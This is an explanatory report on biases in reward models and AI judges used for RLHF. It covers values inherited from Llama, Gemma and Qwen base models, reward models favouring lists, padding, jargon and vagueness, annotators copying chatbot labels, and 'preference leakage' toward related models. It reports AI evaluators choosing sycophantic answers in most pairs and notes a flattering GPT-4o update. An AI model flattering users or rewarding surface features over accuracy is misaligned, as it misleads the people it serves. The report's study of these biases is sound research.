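The argument relies on equations and simulations rather than records of real users. It also assumes that some set of values is best suited to current conditions and that assistants can pull people towards their past values. The paper cites some evidence for the broader idea that AI influences opinions, from a randomised experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy.

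An ordinary reward model can become outdated in a similar way if it keeps learning from old labels. A developer could check for this by having a new sample of people judge the same pairs of answers every year. Each survey would need about 1,470 independent labels to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 60% to 65% in the share who prefer one kind of answer. At $1.30 per label, that would cost about $1,900. The developer would have to recruit people the same way each time, since a different mix of annotators could be mistaken for a change in values. New topics would also need new pairs.

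Such a survey can show that opinion has changed, but someone still has to decide whether the model should change with it. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting a social process is sometimes morally necessary. For example, a developer might update a model every year to match current norms of polite language, but refuse to make it more hostile to a minority even if the public had become more hostile.

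## Which biases remain when the feedback is diverse?

A model can still be biased after its developer mixes human and AI feedback, recruits varied annotators, and retrains and audits every month. Some biases come from the language model that the reward model is built on, so changing the judges barely affects them. Some are preferences that most judges share. Others remain because the judges are less independent than they seem, for instance when annotators ask a chatbot which answer to pick.

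### Values that come from the base model

A reward model keeps some of the values of the language model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* measured this in ten leading public reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama. The researchers wrote 54 versions of a question about the best or worst thing in the world and had each reward model score single words as answers. They compared agency words, which concern individual goals ("freedom", "success"), with communion words, which concern relationships ("love", "family"). Psychologists use both groups to study values.

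When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The group averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d = 0.40–0.43). If both groups followed bell curves, a random result from the higher group would beat one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The difference is one of degree, since even Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words.

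In earlier work by some of the same researchers, a Gemma-based reward model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom". One developer had trained both on the same labels, so the preference data can't explain the difference. The language models they were built on already differed in the same way.

To compare whole models, the researchers used the relation behind DPO, which treats the difference between two language models as a reward. The raw log ratio of probabilities gives huge scores to junk words that neither model would ever write. They therefore weighted it by how often the models use the word. If Gemma gives a word probability p and Llama gives it q, the score is

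½(p + q) · (log q − log p).

A word with a probability of 5% under Gemma and 50% under Llama scores 0.63. A word whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million scores less than 0.00001, although the ratio is a hundred times larger. On this measure, "freedom" scored above "love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma assistants, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The gap mostly grew with model size, so increasing size alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

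The researchers then trained their own reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical settings and data. They used either 77,000 preferences from one collection or between 13,000 and 106,000 from another. In the 77,000-label run, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed for a while and then levelled off without closing. The number of preferences mattered more than which collection they came from. The two models came close together after roughly 100,000 preferences, which would cost $130,000 at the $1.30 per human label that Banerjee and colleagues assumed.

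Unlike an annotator's bias, an inherited value works like a starting guess that evidence gradually outweighs. Suppose that a reward model starts out favouring "freedom" 70% of the time, that this starting guess carries as much weight as 50 labels, and that annotators are evenly split. After 50 relevant labels the model would favour "freedom" 60% of the time, and after 950 labels 51%. Comparisons of recipes or computer code, however, may provide no evidence about freedom and love, whoever makes them. A more varied annotator pool would therefore probably do little to change the inherited value unless the developer also chose prompts on which those values matter.

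Large amounts of data did not always close the gap. A reward model built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, leaned towards communion even more than Gemma did, and it still differed from the others after training on 100,000 preferences. In GRM, an existing series of reward models trained by another team, a wide gap between the Llama and Gemma versions remained after more than 630,000 preferences. GRM training is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its values, so this result may not apply to ordinary reward models.

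The researchers add other caveats. Their training runs used models of only 2 or 3 billion parameters and focused on two dimensions of value, and correcting many at once might require more data. Most of the evidence comes from one-word answers, although earlier work found similar patterns in slightly longer ones. They also did not train policies on these reward models. A gap between two models shows that the labels were not enough to determine how the models rank values, but it doesn't show which model is biased, since there is no correct answer to whether love is better than freedom.

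A policy can inherit the same leaning from both its own baseline and the reward model. Suppose a Gemma-based policy starts out answering "love" twice as often as "freedom", and a Gemma-based reward model scores "love" 0.2 points higher. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of "love" over "freedom" by about 7.4, so the policy chooses "love" 94% of the time. With a neutral reward model, it would choose "love" 67% of the time. Building the reward model on a different family might offset part of the leaning, but a developer would have to check the direction first, because some families, such as Gemma and Qwen, lean the same way.

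### Tastes that judges share

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features that most judges might favour in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. They cite Sharma and colleagues (2023) on sycophancy, and suggest that models may learn to flatter because annotators preferred agreeable answers.

To isolate each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add it, then rewrite the result to remove it. Both answers in a pair were therefore rewrites and differed mainly in that feature. Four reward models, three AI evaluators and human judges compared 100 pairs per feature. Each pair received three human judgments, and the majority decided the human choice. The researchers measured how often each judge chose the answer with the added feature (skew) and how often a model's choice differed from the human majority's (miscalibration).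 The reward models' miscalibration averaged 39.4%.

| Feature added to the answer | How often reward models chose it | How often people chose it |
|---|---|---|
| List formatting | 89.5% | About as often |
| Extra length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |

List formatting is the clearest example of a shared preference. People favored it about as strongly as the reward models did, so adding more people would hardly weaken the bias. In Soumik's small check, however, two people chose formatted answers only 57% of the time. The two studies used different answers, and lists may suit some questions much better than others.

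When judging sycophancy, the three AI evaluators (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the more agreeable answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about half for people. Replacing human labels with AI labels could therefore make a model more flattering. But people didn't reject the flattering answers either, though the rewriting prompt had asked GPT-4o not to overdo the flattery. Even a much wider pool of annotators could, on the whole, not mind being agreed with. OpenAI suspects that users' ratings contributed to the flattery of its April 2025 GPT-4o update.

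In this data, the extra length in longer answers was mostly padding, and people turned those answers down two times out of three. Other studies have found that people favour longer answers, but they used ordinary preference data, where a longer answer often contains more information.

This also explains how a reward model can learn a bias that none of its annotators has. If annotators care only about accuracy, and the answer with a list is more accurate in 65% of pairs because careful answers tend to use lists, every good annotator of any background will choose the list 65% of the time. A reward model can detect a list far more easily than it can check a fact, so it may learn to reward the list. New annotators would reproduce the link between formatting and quality because it is in the answers themselves.

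Bharadwaj and colleagues found signs of this in the data behind all four reward models. When only one of two answers used a list, that answer had been preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it had been preferred 54.4% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, which separated the five features from other differences, the features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. The reward model had learned to give higher scores to features that people mildly disliked.

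Annotators may also rely on the same surface features when they have no firm opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues cite decades of behavioural research in which people formed preferences on the spot from cues in the context, and argue that this is common for the value judgments that matter most in alignment. If the cue is a confident tone or a tidy layout, people who disagree about nearly everything else could still prefer the same responses. Neither Ghafouri and colleagues nor Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated the effect of a confident tone, so its size in current preference data is uncertain.

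### Repairing a known bias directly

A developer can add examples, rather than judges, to break the link between a feature and winning. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the reward models' training data in which neither answer had the feature. They had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to include it, and kept the same winner. They made 500 to 1,000 such examples for each feature, added some ordinary comparisons for two of the features, and trained the reward models further.

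Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average difference between the reward models' skew and people's fell by 10.6 percentage points, to about 10. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. However, the results differed greatly between features.

| Feature | Change in how often reward models chose it | Change in miscalibration (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
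| List formatting | −10.0 points | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Extra length | −15.2 points | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Jargon | −25.8 points | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 points | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 points | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

Agreement with people clearly improved only on jargon and vagueness. The reward models had already chosen lists about as often as people did, and flattery slightly less often, so lowering both rates moved the models further from human preferences. The researchers call this overcorrection. The training design makes it likely because the answer with the feature, such as a list or flattery, loses in every new pair. A reward model can fit these pairs by penalising lists everywhere, even when a user has asked for steps to follow.

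Agreement with people is a doubtful standard for sycophancy, because choosing flattery less often than people do is an improvement if the aim is an honest assistant. The human verdicts were also unreliable. On a scale where a unanimous vote counts as 100% agreement and a two-to-one vote as 67%, annotators scored 74% for sycophancy and 72% for length. Random votes would score 75%, although the option of calling a tie makes that comparison inexact.

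No experiment has compared this repair with adding judges, but we can make a rough estimate for length. If an AI judge chose padded answers 60% of the time and people chose them 34% of the time, an equal mix of their labels would favor padded answers 47% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues repaired length, jargon and vagueness together with 1,500 generated examples, 500 for each, and the rate at which reward models preferred padded answers fell from 60.1% to 45.2%. That is about the reduction expected from replacing half of the AI labels with human ones. For list formatting, adding people would have changed nothing, because people and reward models preferred lists equally often, while the repair lowered the reward models' rate by 10 percentage points.

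The repair is also cheap. Crowdworkers earned $1 per judgment in this study, so measuring one bias with three judgments on each of 100 pairs cost about $300 in pay. A developer can generate the extra examples for far less than the same number of human labels would cost. The main limitation is that someone has to identify the bias first, and a varied group of annotators or auditors can help with that.

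### When annotators use AI

Human labels add less to AI feedback if AI produced some of them. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk summarise texts, and estimated from their keystrokes and writing that 33–46% had used a language model. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that 34% of participants on a major platform admitted using a language model to answer open-ended survey questions, and that AI-written answers were more alike than human ones. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, a survey by Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers reported seeing AI-written answers.

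All of these figures concern writing, the work a chatbot most obviously saves. The best recent evidence covers a much wider range of tasks and gives a much lower rate. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers on Prolific, a research platform, to 712,930 submissions they made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to only 1.00% of the submissions, with no detectable rise over time.

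The contrast with earlier figures arises partly because one case counts workers and the other counts submissions. Of the 408 workers, 68% had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but only 13.5% had used it on 2% or more of their submissions. About 53% of the assisted submissions, or roughly one in every 190 submissions overall, involved choices, ratings or exact answers, the formats closest to preference labels.

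The 1% figure could be too low, because Sehgal and colleagues saw only ChatGPT histories, and 76.5% of the workers who donated them also used another AI service more than once a month. It could also be too high, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly. It may not apply to the contractors who label data for AI companies, whose work is longer and more repetitive. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to contractors on OpenAI projects. One described colleagues using AI "all the time" and losing their jobs for it. Most of the sources were anonymous, and they didn't say what share of workers used AI. Mercor, which employed two of them, prohibits using AI for this work and dismisses people it catches.

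AI use raises the correlation between annotators' errors because two people who consult the same model tend to receive the same mistake. Suppose that each annotator independently takes a label from that model with probability q. Let human errors have a correlation of 0.1 with each other and with the model's errors, and let two labels from the model have a correlation of 0.95, in line with what Yang and colleagues measured. If all labels are equally noisy, the correlation between two annotators' errors is

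ρ = 0.1 · (1 − q²) + 0.95 · q².

The table gives the result for a panel of ten. The last column assumes that people choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time and the model does so 65% of the time.

| Labels taken from AI | Error correlation | Ten annotators are worth | Longer answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 5.3 independent ones | 55.0% |
| 1% | 0.10 | 5.3 | 55.1% |
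| 10% | 0.11 | 5.1 | 56.0% |
| 34% | 0.20 | 3.6 | 58.4% |
| 46% | 0.28 | 2.8 | 59.6% |

The effect is negligible when the copying rate, q, is 1%. At the rates found for writing tasks, a panel of ten would lose a third to nearly half of its value. Bias grows in proportion to q and correlation in proportion to q², so moderate copying shifts the panel's average before it noticeably reduces the panel's independence.

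An average rate of 1% may also hide a problem in a particular dataset. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, the heaviest 5% of users (21 workers) accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. A preference dataset often relies on a small group, so one or two such people could supply a substantial share of its labels. Removing the 21 workers would have cut the rate from 1.00% to 0.40%, so checking individual workers is more promising than recruiting additional ones.

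Annotators who use AI are difficult to detect. Researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues mostly recognised AI use by its writing style or by unusually fast work, but annotators who choose between answers A and B produce no text to examine. Prolific's optional detector also covers only open-ended answers. Clients approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and whose visible instructions banned AI. Screening annotators by how well they agree with one another could even favour those who use the same chatbot.

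Sometimes the developer supplies the AI help. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people labelled the themes in quotations from community discussions, some of them with labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama. In the main dataset, people took 54 seconds per quotation without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. People who saw suggestions felt more confident, and they adopted them often enough to change the overall distribution of labels. The language models scored higher when the researchers evaluated them against the assisted labels.

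Annotators who copy an AI judge's labels are a serious problem for any method that uses human labels to correct the judge. In an earlier example, the judge chose longer answers 10 points too often, and a random sample of human labels revealed the error. If annotators had copied the judge on a third of those pairs, the sample would have shown an error of only 6.7 points, and the other 3.3 would have gone uncorrected. Annotators who check an AI judge should therefore give their own label before they see the judge's.

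AI judges' labels also depend on human preferences, because most of these judges are assistants that developers have trained on such preferences. They may therefore have already learned human tastes for lists or agreement, and a developer who combines their labels with people's may be counting the same taste twice. It is unknown how much of the error that people and current AI judges share comes from this training, since both also learn from the same kinds of text.

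### When the AI judge is related to the model

AI judges can also favour a model trained on their own or a related model's answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, named this effect after data leakage, in which a model has already seen the test questions. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained small "student" models, each to imitate one teacher's answers. The three teachers then judged the students' answers against each other on 1,305 test questions.

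The leakage score measures how much more often each judge prefers its own student than the other judge does. For one student, it is

(own judge's win rate − average of the two judges' win rates) / (average of the two judges' win rates),

and the researchers average this over both students. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

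With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. If the students were about equally good, a score of 23.6% means that the two judges gave the same student win rates about 24 points apart. GPT-4o and Llama may still be biased despite their near-zero score, because the score detects only differences between judges and both may rate the same style highly.

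The researchers then varied the relationship between the judge and the model that supplied the training data, using GPT-4o and Gemini.

| How the judge and the data source are related | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data source trained on the judge's own answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Buying judges from different companies may not make them independent, because one company may have trained its model on answers from another's. Developers often don't disclose this, so an outside auditor can't easily find out which models' answers a judge was trained on.

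The leakage score was lower, at 5.2%, when the student learned from preferences through DPO. In this setup the AI judge only chose between two of the student's own answers, which is closer to ordinary RLHF, where the judge labels answers without writing them. The lower score suggests that the largest risk comes from having one model write the example answers, label the preferences and evaluate the result. Leakage rose steadily with the share of related synthetic data, and the researchers found no threshold below which it disappeared.

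Much of the effect comes from style. The judges were not much better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, but a small classifier correctly identified which of three students wrote an answer in 82.4% of cases. In a separate test, having another model rewrite the answers to remove their distinctive style lowered the GPT and Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%. Telling the judge to be fair didn't help. Calibrating it on a separate set of examples worked best, cutting Li and colleagues' measure of error against human labels from 17.8 to 7.3.

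Leakage makes errors in the training labels more correlated with errors in the evaluation. All the judges in this experiment date from 2024 or earlier, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current models.

### The remaining biases and the three remedies

Few experiments have tested a remedy directly against these biases, so much of the table below is inference from how each bias arises.

| Bias | Mixing human and AI feedback | A more varied annotator pool | Repeated re-evaluation |
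|---|---|---|---|
| Values inherited from the base model | Inferred: little effect, because the same base model learns from both sources | Inferred: little effect unless the labels concern those values | Measured: more labels narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma. Inferred: extra rounds help by adding relevant labels |
| Taste for lists and formatting | Measured: studies disagree on whether AI judges have it more strongly than people | Inferred: little effect where people share the taste | Measured: emoji use rose at Meta after many rounds of fresh feedback |
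| Padding, jargon and vagueness | Measured: people chose them less often than reward models did. Inferred: adding human labels helps | Inferred: little further effect while these features accompany better answers | Inferred: helps only if new pairs separate the feature from quality |
| Sycophancy | Measured: AI evaluators chose it more often than people. Inferred: adding human labels helps but doesn't remove it | Inferred: little effect if most people don't mind flattery | Inferred: ratings from users may strengthen it |
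| Annotators' use of AI | Inferred: the two sources share more errors | Measured: 5% of workers supplied 64% of assisted work. Inferred: removing them helps more than recruiting others | Inferred: continues while the same workers remain |
| Relatedness of judge and model | Measured: leakage fell as the share of related data fell | Inferred: no effect on the AI judge's errors | Measured: leakage was much lower with a more distant judge. Inferred: repeating the audit with the same judge doesn't help |
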